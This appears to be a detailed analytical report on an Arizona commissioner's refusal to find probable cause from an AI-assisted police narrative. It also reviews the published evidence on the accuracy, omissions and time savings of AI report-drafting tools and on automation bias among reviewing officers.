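Reporters have published only a few passages of the order releasing Quidera, but these are enough to reconstruct Fenzel's reasoning. Going by the passages that ABC15 quoted, his argument had five steps:

1. To find probable cause, the court must weigh the facts alleged in the narrative.
2. According to the notice at the end of the narrative, AI helped to generate it.
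3. The notice describes the facts as "based" on the trooper's account, and nobody attached that account.
4. Without more information about what the AI did, the court cannot tell whether the allegations came from the trooper or from the software.
5. The court therefore cannot weigh the allegations, so it cannot determine probable cause.

Few people would dispute the first three steps. The trouble starts with the fourth. Fenzel put the word "based" in quotation marks, apparently because a text can be based on someone's account and still depart from it. He gave two examples of what the AI might have written: the officer's observations and the "signature of affiant officer." (An affiant is the person who signs a statement and vouches for its truth.)

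The fifth step assumes that a court must know who "authored" an allegation before it can weigh it, though Fenzel did not state this assumption in the published passages. "Authored" can mean either composing the sentence or supplying the fact. If the trooper told the software about a smell of alcohol, and the software turned this into a formal sentence about an intoxicating beverage, the software composed the sentence but the trooper supplied the fact. If the trooper never mentioned a smell, and the software added one because DUI reports usually include it, the allegation did not come from any witness. Fenzel's wording covers both situations, but only an invented fact would weaken the case for probable cause.

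### Does a signature make the text the officer's own?

The most obvious objection to the order is that an officer who signs the certification on the Arizona Supreme Court's Form IV takes responsibility for the text, whoever typed it. The trooper had apparently signed the statement, since Fenzel referred to the signature. DPS also told ABC News that the trooper remains the author.

Arizona law already lets officers vouch for text that someone else wrote. A prosecutor who charges a person by complaint can attach an affidavit in which a police officer swears "on information and belief" that the complaint is accurate, according to the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Law enforcement officer; affidavit; definition* (2026).

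The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Campbell v. United States* (1963), where the witness had not signed anything. The day after a bank robbery, FBI agent John Toomey interviewed Dominic Staula, a customer who had seen it. Toomey took notes by hand and recited the account back to Staula, who agreed that it was right. Hours later, Toomey dictated a report from his notes and memory. A secretary typed it, and Toomey checked it and destroyed the notes.

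The defense lawyers wanted this report because it conflicted with Staula's trial testimony that there had been three robbers. According to the report, he had not seen a third man in the bank. The federal Jencks Act entitled the defense to the report if it counted as Staula's own statement, and the majority held that it did. A witness can adopt a statement without writing or signing it, and the report apparently differed from the notes only in its grammar, its order and some details irrelevant to the dispute.

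By this reasoning, a trooper who signs a narrative written by software adopts it more clearly than Staula adopted Toomey's report. (*Campbell* interprets a federal law on sharing evidence, so it is only an analogy for a probable cause decision in Arizona.) But the case also supports Fenzel's position. The justices could treat the changes as minor because a trial judge had heard Toomey and Staula testify about how the report was made. Fenzel had no such testimony, so he knew that software had worked on the trooper's account but not whether it had corrected the grammar or added facts. Even with the testimony, three justices dissented and compared the majority's reasoning to a Rube Goldberg cartoon, in which an absurdly complicated machine performs a simple task.

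A signature makes the officer answerable for mistakes, even if AI helped write the report. It is also evidence that the text is true, but its strength depends on how carefully the officer read the draft. Still, the trooper was describing a traffic stop from earlier that day or the night before, and would have known whether there had been a smell of alcohol or bottles on the floor. Since probable cause is a low standard, the signature was a good reason to take at least the main allegations seriously.

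Fenzel's doubt about the signature itself is harder to defend. On two completed copies of the Arizona Supreme Court's form from May 2026, the officer's name is typed next to an agency and a serial number. A commissioner can't tell from such a form who entered the name, but that is equally true when an officer has typed the whole narrative, and nothing in the coverage suggests that Truleo signs forms. Perhaps Fenzel meant that he couldn't tell what the trooper was vouching for by signing, which would be a more reasonable concern.

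### Hearsay and invented facts

At this stage, courts accept evidence much less direct than a trooper's own account, including hearsay. On one of the completed forms from May 2026, for example, the officer relied partly on jail staff who had seen a blow. It may seem odd for a commissioner to accept an officer's retelling of what a jail worker saw but reject a program's retelling of what the trooper saw.

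But hearsay comes from a person. A judge can consider how the jail worker knew about the blow and whether she had a reason to lie, and lawyers can later call her to testify. When a language model adds a detail that nobody supplied, the detail has no honest informant or source of knowledge behind it, and lawyers have no one to call about it. A commissioner who knew that the detail was invented should therefore give it no weight.

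Fenzel did not know whether any detail was invented. How much that uncertainty mattered depends partly on how many details could be false without defeating probable cause. The narrative contained six main allegations that supported the DUI charge: the speed, the poor lane-keeping, the smell of alcohol, the red and watery eyes, the result of the eye test and the open containers. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a one-in-ten chance of being an invention that the trooper signed without noticing. If these errors were independent, at least four of the six allegations would be genuine about 98% of the time. With a one-in-five chance, the figure would be about 90%. Most combinations of four would probably be enough for an arrest.

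This calculation's weak point is that it assumes the errors are independent. If the trooper gave the software almost no information, it might have invented most of the details together. Fenzel therefore had more reason to worry about an almost entirely invented narrative than about a stray mistake. The speeding charge was also more vulnerable to an error than the DUI charge, because it depended on a single figure.

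### What the notice told the court

According to the notice, the software had not made anything up, and all of the facts and statements came "solely" from the officer's account. In the published passages, Fenzel repeated the word "based" but not "solely." This weakens his reading, because a narrative based solely on that account should not contain facts from anywhere else.

Fenzel could have answered that the notice proves little. If DPS or Truleo attaches the same sentences to every report, they will appear below inaccurate narratives as well as accurate ones. They count as evidence only because the trooper signed a document containing them, so their value depends on whether the trooper had checked it.

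DPS requires troopers to review each draft against the evidence, but the notice did not state that this trooper had done so. Fenzel could have inferred it from the certification on the form, because certifying that information is true implies having read it. An explicit sentence would have been better. Its absence was a reason for caution, but not a strong reason to set aside every allegation in the statement.

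Nobody seems to have established at the hearing how the trooper wrote the narrative, and none of the coverage mentions anyone questioning the trooper. Form IV has a space for the arresting officer's duty phone number, so the court may have been able to call and ask. But it is doubtful whether a commissioner should phone one side's witness during a hearing, and a prosecutor, if one was present, would have been a more natural person to do it.

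Under *Gates*, Fenzel was entitled to ask for more information, but insisting on it meant releasing Quidera.

The order also puts officers who disclose their use of AI at a disadvantage. If the trooper had used the same software but left out the notice, Fenzel would have had no visible reason to object.

### How much help can an officer have?

Police officers have always had some help writing their reports. Fenzel's concern looks trivial for some kinds of help and serious for others.

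A spell-checker is the easiest case. It can do harm, for instance by changing an unusual surname to a common one, but it doesn't propose new facts. No commissioner would require a list of its corrections before reading a narrative.

A typist who takes dictation has more influence over the text. The secretary who typed Toomey's report could have misheard a word or skipped a line. But a typist works from what the officer said and has no reason to add bloodshot eyes the officer didn't mention. If the officer reads the page afterwards, a court has little reason to worry about the typist's involvement.

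Standard phrases raise a problem closer to Fenzel's. An officer who pastes in a stock sentence about the smell of alcohol is using someone else's words, and the sentence may describe a typical drunk driver better than the one at the roadside. This problem predates language models. If a court accepts pasted phrases without comment, it can't consistently reject a narrative just because the officer didn't compose the wording. But an officer who pastes phrases has to choose each one, and so has to decide, at least briefly, that it applies.

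An interpreter changes every word of a witness's account and can also alter its meaning by choosing a stronger or weaker word. But the court can find out who the interpreter was, ask about their qualifications and, if necessary, call them to testify. So even a completely reworded account can still be used if the meaning came from the witness and someone can check it.

Fenzel's concern starts to apply when a language model tidies an officer's notes. Unlike a typist, the model may add a plausible detail or remove a "maybe". The risk is modest if the notes are full, because the model has few gaps to fill and the officer, who wrote the notes recently, has a good chance of noticing a change. A court could also remove most of the doubt by comparing the notes with the finished text, which supports Fenzel's complaint that the original account was missing.

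The concern is much stronger when a model writes from a body-camera transcript, because the software then selects the facts as well as the words, and the officer may read its version of events before writing their own. Law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) describes officers filling in the blanks of a pre-written draft. Officers must approve the final version, but AI generates most of its text and structure, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*.

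What a report leaves out can matter even if every sentence in it is accurate. In *Palermo v. United States* (1959), another Jencks Act case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a government agent's 600-word memorandum summarizing parts of a three-and-a-half-hour interrogation was not the witness's "statement" under the Act. A Draft One narrative can compress a long recording to a similar length. The comparison is imperfect because the police officer signs the narrative, taking responsibility for what it leaves out, and because the narrative can be checked against the recording, though the commissioner probably had not seen the recording.

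In the most extreme case, an officer might type two lines, such as "DUI stop on I-10, driver arrested, open containers in car," and ask a model for a full report. A US immigration agent did something close to this with ChatGPT. The model could add a speed, a smell, watery eyes and a failed eye test to the officer's two lines simply because these are common in DUI reports. Almost none of the detail would come from a witness, and the officer's signature would be the only reason to believe it. Fenzel's reasoning fully applies here. A commissioner who knew that a narrative was written this way should not treat its details as evidence, even if they happened to be true.

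Where Quidera's case falls in this range depends on what the trooper gave the software, which is unknown. If the trooper dictated a full account, as the wording of the notice suggests, Truleo did something between typing and tidying notes, and the risk was small. If the trooper supplied only a recording or a few lines, the risk was much greater, and the report could still have carried the same notice.

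This is the best argument for the order. Fenzel asked about the "nature and extent" of the AI's contribution, and an answer would have let him judge how much to worry. But he did not have to assume the worst without one. He had a specific narrative, a signature and a notice attributing every fact to the trooper, which together made wholesale invention unlikely. He had good grounds to ask for more information and to discount the narrative somewhat while he lacked it, but much weaker grounds for treating the narrative as impossible to weigh.

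### What the Gilbert order adds

In the Gilbert case, Fenzel discounted the narrative but did not set it aside. ABC15 reported that he found probable cause on the two misdemeanor charges but gave the evidence "limited" weight because he had little information about the AI's contribution.

Fenzel had therefore noticed the same gap in both cases, but it prevented a finding of probable cause only in Quidera's. The amount of AI involvement doesn't explain the difference well. The Gilbert officer used Draft One, which normally starts from a camera recording. If the DPS trooper dictated the Quidera narrative, the software probably contributed more to the Gilbert narrative, which Fenzel accepted.

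A better explanation is that the Gilbert officer expressly confirmed reviewing the text, while the trooper's notice included no such assurance. If that is why the outcomes differed, Fenzel objected in the Quidera order less to AI than to the lack of assurance that a human had checked its work.

This reading makes the two orders consistent, but it gives standard wording a lot of importance. The Gilbert officer's acknowledgment was Axon's default text, which an officer can accept without reading the report closely. A suspect's release could then depend on which company's product the police department bought, or which notice it chose, even if the officers took equal care.

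Fenzel may instead have changed his approach. ABC15 first reported the Quidera order on the day of the Gilbert arrest, and under the 24-hour rule the Gilbert hearing should have taken place that day or the next. No one has reported whether the publicity, a lawyer's argument or the officer's acknowledgment influenced him.

Either way, the Gilbert order makes the Quidera order harder to defend. Once Fenzel accepted that uncertainty about AI could reduce a narrative's weight without eliminating it, he needed a reason to give the trooper's account no weight at all. That account was detailed and first-hand, and would normally have established probable cause easily. It would probably have been enough even if he had given it much less weight because of the missing assurance.

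The Gilbert order leaves some uncertainty about what "limited" weight means in practice, because Fenzel did not say how much the weight was reduced. The reduction did not prevent a finding of probable cause on the misdemeanors, but it might matter in a closer case, such as one where a single ambiguous observation supports the charge.

Fenzel's ruling on the felony charge also did not depend on the use of AI. Even if every sentence of the narrative was true, it did not show that the alleged victim reasonably feared imminent injury.

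The police department's later statement to ABC15 makes the incident sound more serious. According to the department, one victim reported that the woman picked up a knife and held it in front of the victim's face, and family members then locked themselves in a room and waited for officers. Those details could suggest fear of an imminent injury. Nobody has published the report's full narrative, so it is unclear whether it omitted them or whether Fenzel read them and found them insufficient. If the AI-assisted report did omit them, the omission would have hurt the prosecution, though an officer writing alone could have left them out too.

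The Maricopa County Attorney's Office referred the charges to the Gilbert Prosecutor's Office for review. Town prosecutors in Arizona generally handle misdemeanors, so county prosecutors may have decided not to pursue the felony.

### Reactions from police and lawyers

Gilbert police knew of no other commissioner in the county's superior court who was even "noting these concerns," which suggests that Fenzel's approach is unusual. This evidence is limited, though, because the department would know mainly about its own cases. Other commissioners could share his doubts without writing them into an order, or may have seen few narratives with an AI notice.

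DPS's description of the trooper as the author is a good answer if Fenzel was asking who is responsible for the statement, but less helpful if he was asking how the trooper produced it. A department's policy can make someone responsible for a report, but it can't establish that this person supplied every fact in it.

Bryan Schwartz, an associate clinical professor of law at the University of Arizona, told ABC15 that his main concern was reliability. He wants a report to match exactly what the officer saw, and how the officer "observed and felt about the situation." That standard is demanding for the first day of a case, when a commissioner needs only reasonable grounds. It makes more sense for the report lawyers use later, when small differences in wording can matter. Schwartz also said that police and courts were using AI inconsistently and that police, lawyers and judges all needed rules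 for handling such evidence. ABC15 did not quote him as saying that Fenzel had ruled correctly.

Other lawyers had raised similar concerns before Fenzel's order. Ferguson points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it shapes decisions about probable cause, detention and plea bargains. *Generative Suspicion*, a Criminal Legal News article about his work for defense lawyers, adds that it is uncertain how the prompts given to a model affect the report that judges read. A similar uncertainty troubled Fenzel, although neither Ferguson nor the article was discussing Quidera's case.

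The ACLU opposes police use of these tools altogether. An officer who starts from the model's draft may be influenced by it, and signing the report does not undo that influence.

Some prosecutors are wary too. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief for district attorneys, warns of inaccuracy, bias and serious legal problems, and encourages them to consider these risks when setting their own policies. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refused to accept AI-assisted narratives, according to Criminal Legal News' *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public*. That is stricter than Fenzel's position, since he accepted such a narrative in Gilbert. But a prosecutor's office can refuse a whole category of reports as policy and ask police to write new ones, while a commissioner has to decide whether a particular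 person can stay in jail based on the papers available that day.

Maricopa County's prosecutors have taken a milder approach by offering police sample wording for a fuller disclosure. No news outlet has reported that the prosecutors asked a higher court to review either of Fenzel's orders.

### Whether other courts must follow the order

Other courts do not have to follow Fenzel's reasoning. Arizona trial courts, like those elsewhere in the United States, must follow the published decisions of the appeals courts above them, but not the rulings of other trial judges or commissioners. Another commissioner could read the same narrative and notice and find probable cause.

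The order was also narrow within Quidera's own case. Under *Rule 4.2. Initial Appearance*, the magistrate decides probable cause "for purposes of release from custody." Fenzel did not decide whether a jury could hear the trooper's account or whether the narrative was admissible.

Even a decision about release made at the initial appearance need not be final. In *Segura v. Cunanan*, a 2008 Arizona Court of Appeals case, a commissioner had ordered Segura held without bail at his initial appearance. After the state charged him with forgery, his lawyer asked for a new hearing on the conditions of release, and the presiding criminal judge granted one before a different commissioner. The route would not be identical in Quidera's case, because the state would be asking for stricter conditions, whereas Segura was trying to get out of jail.

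An appeals court could settle the matter for the whole state if a suitable case reached it. Quidera's case is not an obvious candidate, because he is already free and charged, and neither side has much to gain from arguing about the first day of his detention. A better test would be a case where a commissioner relied on an AI-assisted narrative to keep someone in jail and the defense challenged the decision while the person was still there.

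Until then, the order will influence only people who find it persuasive or want to avoid the inconvenience it causes. A police department that wants to avoid another release can easily have its officers state what the software did and confirm that they checked the result. Defense lawyers can cite Fenzel's reasoning to other commissioners, who are free to reject it.

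## How accurate AI-drafted reports are

Nobody has published an error rate for Truleo, Draft One or any competing product, so a court has no published figure to help it decide how much weight to give Fenzel's doubt. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from individual mistakes that someone happened to notice and from studies in which experts rated finished reports. Researchers know more about whether the tools save time, which is the main reason police departments buy them.

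### Wrong transcripts, invented facts and omissions

A draft can be wrong because the transcript misrepresents what people said at the scene. The software may transcribe a word incorrectly, attribute it to the wrong person, or include speech that had nothing to do with the incident. Even with a perfect transcript, the language model may invent a fact or reverse one. The draft may also leave out something important, which is harder to notice than a false sentence because there is nothing on the page to check.

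The Utah draft turned an officer into a frog because the software treated a film's dialogue as part of the police call, though it may have transcribed every word correctly. KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write* describes a more ordinary case. In September 2024, Officer Wendy Venegas of East Palo Alto, California, spoke in Spanish to a 14-year-old girl who said her father had struck or pushed her boyfriend. Draft One then got some of the speakers and family relationships wrong. Venegas called such mistakes small and easy to correct, which they were for her because she had been there. A prosecutor reading the same draft would have had more trouble, since an assault case depends on who did what to whom.

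AI tools can also get names and numbers wrong. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, spent seven months testing Form One, an Axon tool that fills in the boxes on police forms. Officers complained in emails that it recorded the wrong names and license plates even when these were stated clearly in the footage. Forbes obtained the emails, and Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quoted them. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the product, implying that the finished version would be better.

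In *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, Fradella and White (2026) describe a Draft One error that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the camera footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that." Police found the error while testing the tool on a past case, so it did no harm. In a live case, it could have given a court a false reason to treat the suspect as dangerous. The software may have missed the word "no" in the recording, or the model may have misinterpreted an accurate transcript.

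An AI-assisted report in King County, Washington, was "otherwise excellent" but mentioned an officer "who was not even at the scene," according to a prosecutors' memo quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The model may have invented the officer's presence, or picked up a name from the police radio and placed that person at the scene. Models can also invent details in witness statements. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a paper on the risks of language models in policing, cites an addition that reviewers found in a statement generated by an experimental tool called ADA.

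Police who have tried Draft One say its reports routinely leave things out. When police in Anchorage, Alaska, tested it, officers had to add things they had seen but not mentioned aloud, the deputy chief told Alaska Public Media. Rebecca Baum, an assistant district attorney in San Mateo County, California, told KQED that officers need to stay closely involved in the writing so that they don't leave something out. She was especially concerned about losing details that suggest a person is innocent, which prosecutors must hand over to the defense.

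The software can also prevent omissions. The Oklahoma City sergeant's draft included the color of the car the suspects had run from, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant did not remember hearing, according to Fortune (2024). The sergeant called the draft "100% accurate" and better than anything he could have written. An officer chasing suspects may miss a remark that the microphone picks up. So a draft from audio could plausibly include more of what people said than an officer's own report, but less of what the officer saw.

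These incidents show that each kind of error occurs, but not how often. Most became public because an officer caught the mistake, and mistakes that nobody caught are missing from the record. Newspapers are also more likely to report a ridiculous error than a wrong street number.

The Federation of American Scientists offers slightly better evidence from a 2025 research project at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers produced reports with three kinds of generative AI and found inaccuracies that mattered, including the invented refusal of medical transport. Error rates varied by product and by type of report, perhaps because some incidents are more complicated. Draft One's error rate on burglary reports would therefore be a poor guide to Truleo's on drunk-driving reports.

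### How police supervisors rated the reports

In the most informative study of report quality, the criminologist Ian Adams and his colleagues recruited 92 law enforcement supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years. They completed 354 evaluations of 80 reports without knowing which involved AI. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU.

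The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. Adams estimated that the difference would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The study found no reliable difference in overall quality, a measure that combined the separate ratings.

The accuracy result has a p-value of 0.038, so if AI made no difference to the ratings, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 26 comparisons. That would be fairly persuasive if the researchers had measured only accuracy, but they compared the reports on six dimensions, which made it more likely that at least one would show a striking difference by chance. However, all six estimates were unfavorable to AI. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six would point the same way only about 3% of the time. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because a supervisor who dislikes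 a report may mark it down on several dimensions at once.

More fundamentally, the study measured only perceived accuracy. A supervisor can notice that a report contradicts itself or has a suspicious gap, but has to compare it with the footage to discover that a woman denied a threat. The ratings might therefore not reflect the most dangerous errors, which are consistent with the rest of the story. They could also be too low for a report that is correct but badly explained.

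It is unclear what the supervisors were reacting to. Their guesses about which reports were AI-assisted were no better than chance. Computer analysis found that the AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read, but the supervisors' ratings did not follow those measures. The supervisors may have noticed missing visual detail, since they also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete.

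The supervisors would have approved only about 22% of the reports, whether or not officers used AI. That rate matches earlier estimates of how many reports pass on the first attempt in real departments. Supervisors can reject a report for poor grammar or a missing detail, so the other 78% did not necessarily all contain false statements.

Axon's own study was more favorable. The company asked 24 experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion to rate narratives on a five-point scale, again without knowing which ones involved Draft One. According to Axon, the AI-assisted narratives scored higher on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The experts did not rate accuracy. The two studies may not conflict, because a narrative can use the right terms and flow well while getting a fact wrong. The independent study still deserves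 more weight, since Axon was testing a product it sells.

### Research on Truleo in Arizona

These studies tested Draft One, and researchers know much less about the Truleo tool that the trooper used. Truleo's dictation option should avoid some of the errors in the Draft One incidents, because an officer speaking alone in a patrol car is unlikely to have a film playing in the background or several people talking at once. But the model could still change the officer's meaning while tidying the wording.

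Arizona State University researchers held focus groups with 78 officers and 15 sergeants at three Arizona agencies that use Truleo. The groups appear to be part of a larger evaluation led by the criminologist Michael White, who co-wrote the article about the Australian error. According to the university, the philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures funded the evaluation with a $501,238 grant. But the evaluation concerns Truleo's software for reviewing body-camera footage. Arnold Ventures says it uses a randomized trial to examine what officers and supervisors think of the software and whether the software affects behavior such as stops, arrests and use of force.

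Focus groups can show whether officers trust a product and what irritates them about it, but not how many facts it gets wrong, because officers report only the mistakes they notice. Their views of camera review also may not apply to report writing at all. So even in Arizona, where researchers have studied Truleo closely, a commissioner could not look up how reliably it turns a trooper's account into a narrative.

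### Do the tools save time?

Axon's publicity for Draft One quoted an officer whose department had supposedly cut its report-writing time by 82%. Adams, Barter and colleagues tested the claim in *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomized trial with the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Random assignment matters because officers who choose a new tool may already be faster writers or better with computers. They also registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not pick whichever method gave the most interesting result.

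Across 755 reports, Draft One made no statistically significant difference to the time between an officer opening a new report and sending it for review. The department's records system logged both times.

The main estimate was a saving of about 30 minutes per report, but it is nearly useless because the published figures are compatible with anything from a saving of more than 100 minutes to a loss of almost 50. The estimate is probably this imprecise because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. An officer might open a report, leave for another call and finish it the next day, and the system would count the whole gap as writing time.

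Other versions of the analysis reduce the influence of these extreme cases. One used the logarithm of each report's duration and found a saving of about 2%, with a plausible range from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. Another left out reports that took four hours or more and found that officers with Draft One were about two minutes slower, with a range from six minutes faster to ten minutes slower. The same paper also used 6,084 reports from a full year to compare how each group's times changed once the trial began, and again found no significant saving.

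These results are strong evidence against an 82% saving in Manchester, but they don't rule out a saving of 5% or 10%, which could still be valuable. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. For an officer who spends two hours, a 10% saving would be 12 minutes a day, or an hour over a five-day week.

Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons why Draft One made so little difference. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, so they were not writing from scratch. Besides writing the narrative, officers also have to enter details separately for each person they spoke to and each piece of evidence they collected, and Draft One did not do this for them. Axon's Form One is meant to automate some of that data entry, but one Lafayette officer complained that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took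 three minutes because of corrections.

The Manchester trial was limited to one department in 2024 and to officers who were willing to take part. Adams told KQED that the finding concerned "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time." Every shift got a new commander as the study began, and an officer-involved shooting in the last week took up much of the department's attention. These disruptions affected both groups, so they should not have favored either, but they make Manchester a less typical place to test a new tool.

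Anchorage's police department reached a similar conclusion without a randomized trial. It tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The deputy chief had hoped it would save significant time, but reviewing the drafts took up much of the time saved by generating them, the EFF reported. Adams also pointed the ACLU to a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

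Other departments report saving a lot of time. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, according to KQED. Police in Campbell, California, said it saved their officers about 50 hours in the first month. Sims reported that one Heber City officer credited Code Four, a competing product, with saving him six to eight hours a week.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each department counts as writing a report. The Oklahoma City sergeant normally spent 30 to 45 minutes on a report like the one Draft One produced in eight seconds, but the eight seconds cover only the first draft. His recording lasted nearly an hour, so checking the draft properly against it could take longer than writing the report from memory. Manchester counted all the time until the officer submitted the report, including checking and data entry.

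That probably doesn't explain the whole gap with Fort Collins. Manchester reports previously took about 55 minutes on average, so if Draft One had saved 15 minutes on the narrative and left the rest of the work unchanged, the total time would have fallen by about 27%. The trial's designers calculated that it was large enough to detect a saving of ten minutes, and most versions of the analysis suggest that a saving of 15 minutes is unlikely.

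The choice of incidents may account for more of the difference. If Fort Collins officers used Draft One mainly for simple calls and wrote up the complicated ones themselves, the AI-assisted reports would have been quicker to write even if the software saved no time. Nobody has published enough detail about the Fort Collins comparison to tell whether this happened. Manchester's random assignment made this distortion much less likely.

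Officers' impressions of how much time they save are less reliable than measured times. Adams told RTI International that when his team later asked the Manchester officers who had used Draft One whether it saved them time, about half said yes. He attributed this partly to wishful thinking, since officers badly want a tool that shortens their paperwork. Editing a draft may also feel easier than writing from scratch, even when it takes as long. Venegas told KQED that the software helped her get past writer's block after a long day. That is a real benefit, but it would not free officers for patrol.

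Time savings also affect accuracy, because the easiest way to save time is to check less. An officer who reads a draft once and signs it will finish sooner than one who plays back the recording. Time figures alone can't show whether officers are writing faster or reviewing less carefully, so a department that reports large savings needs to find out which.

### Newer models

The Manchester trial tested a version of Draft One that ran on GPT-4. The supervisors in the rating study also read reports from a randomized trial, apparently the same one, so both sets of results may describe software from the spring of 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since then. A current model should be less likely to reverse a sentence or mistake a film for a police call, so the 2024 results may no longer hold.

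No published study has tested how much better the newer models are at drafting police reports. That would require running old and new models on the same recordings and comparing their drafts with the footage. The Australian error shows that mistakes have continued, but one case isn't enough to tell whether they have become rarer.

*OmniEye* (2026) addresses part of the problem with a system that analyzes both audio and video from body cameras. The system can check each section of a transcript against the original audio, and its rules forbid inventing dialogue and require it to mark unclear audio. It also keeps track of each speaker across the recording, which could prevent confusion like that in East Palo Alto. These features target the right errors, but a model may still invent dialogue when instructed not to. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) also remains a problem. The title of an October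 paper, *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (2026), calls it unreliable on police recordings.

A better language model could generate better questions for the officer, but it would not help much with omissions if it still received only audio. It also would not shorten the time an officer needs to check a draft against a recording, unless police came to trust the software enough to check less.

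Police trials of Draft One could supply some of the missing evidence. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police tested it in eight British Columbia detachments from August 2025 to January 2026, and officers used it for about 800 reports, according to CTV News. That averages about two reports for each of the 380 potential users, so many officers must have used it rarely or not at all. The force was still reviewing the tool when it described the trial in March, and it gave no accuracy figures.

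### The missing comparison with human writers

Even a precise error rate for AI-drafted reports would be hard to interpret, because no study has measured how often officers make factual errors when they write reports on their own. If one in 20 statements in AI-assisted reports were wrong, that would be an improvement if officers writing alone got one in ten wrong, but alarming if they got one in 100 wrong. Ian White, a police captain in Campbell, told KQED that all human activity involves error and that he expected AI to make reports more accurate, but nobody has the figures to show whether he is right.

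Existing research on police reports and camera footage mostly does not measure how often reports are wrong. Anderson, Jones and Strange (2025), in *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*, studied how the public reacts when an officer's report conflicts with the footage, not how often the two conflict. The University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research described a study of more than 1,700 encounters involving New York City police. One of its researchers said the recordings gave "a far clearer picture of officer behavior than written police reports alone." This suggests that ordinary reports leave out a great deal, but it does not provide an error rate.

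A useful study would randomly assign officers to write with or without AI, then have independent reviewers compare every important statement with the footage and other evidence. The reviewers would need to count errors in both the first draft and the submitted report, since an invented fact matters much less if the officer removes it. They would also have to separate trivial errors, such as a misspelled street name, from serious ones, such as an invented threat that could keep someone in jail. They couldn't independently check some statements, such as that a driver's breath smelled of alcohol, and would have to ask the officer about those.

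Some departments have tried simpler checks. Boulder police ran monthly audits that compared AI-drafted reports with video, and Oklahoma City compared them with reports written by officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Boulder's police chief told the COPS Office that he had seen no problems with Draft One and that the reports impressed prosecutors. This is encouraging, but he could have meant either that the audits found no errors or that nothing they found caused trouble in court. Outside researchers would struggle to find out which, because Axon's design of Draft One leaves no meaningful way to audit its use, according to the EFF.

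The lack of a human baseline also makes it harder to judge Fenzel's approach in the Gilbert case, where he gave an AI-assisted narrative less weight than he presumably would have given one the officer had typed. The supervisors' lower accuracy ratings offer some support for giving AI-assisted reports slightly less weight, at least those drafted with the 2024 version of Draft One. But the ratings don't show how much less weight is appropriate, or whether the same should apply to a narrative that a trooper dictated to Truleo.

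## Whether an officer's review and signature catch errors

Police departments defend AI-written first drafts by saying that an officer who was at the scene corrects them before anyone relies on them. They don't claim the drafts are free of errors. If the officer's check works, a commissioner has little reason to care how often the software makes mistakes or how much of the narrative it wrote.

### What the DPS and Gilbert rules require

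Under the rules Garcia described to ABC News, a DPS trooper must check the draft against the camera footage and other evidence before a supervisor reviews it. The trooper is also responsible for the report's completeness, so he or she must add anything important the draft left out as well as remove false statements. Gilbert police require the same two checks, and the statement ABC15 published cites section 1201.40 of the department's general orders for the requirement that a supervisor approve the report.

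If officers follow these rules, that largely resolves Fenzel's doubt. If the trooper checked every sentence against memory and the recording and removed any errors, a witness could vouch for every remaining allegation, whoever wrote the sentence.

A court can rely on an officer's review and signature only if the review happens before the court receives the statement and can catch the errors that matter. The review may not happen in time, because watching the footage of a stop takes about as long as the stop did, and the supervisor's review may come only after the initial appearance.

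The footage can confirm when and where a stop took place and most of what people did, but it can't confirm a smell and may not show how a driver's eyes moved during a test. In a DUI case without a blood alcohol reading, much of the evidence consists of such observations, which the trooper can check only against memory.

A supervisor who wasn't there can't check the report against memory. Neither department has said publicly that its supervisors watch the footage, and without doing so they would probably miss an invented detail that fits the story.

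### The flight-simulator experiment

People who work with automated systems tend to defer to them, which psychologists call automation bias. It produces errors of commission, when someone follows a false instruction, and errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka described the method in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. Eighty students each used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and they had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point or a gauge moved into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told all the students that the gauges were always right,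 and warned those with the aid that it could be wrong.

The session included 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students without the aid caught 97% of those six events, while students with it caught 59%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, but her average of 2.44 misses out of six is a 59% catch rate. Aviation Today (2000) also reported a 41% miss rate from the published paper.) The aid also gave six false instructions, each contradicted by the gauges or the map. The students followed about four of them on average.

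They made these mistakes even though they knew the aid was fallible. On average, they guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. So warning officers that AI makes mistakes, as Axon does in its user guide, may not be enough to make them look for them.

Students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They did better than the others when the aid was right but much worse when it was wrong. AI drafting could similarly reduce the total number of errors in police reports while making the software's own errors more likely to go uncorrected.

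### How far the result applies to police reports

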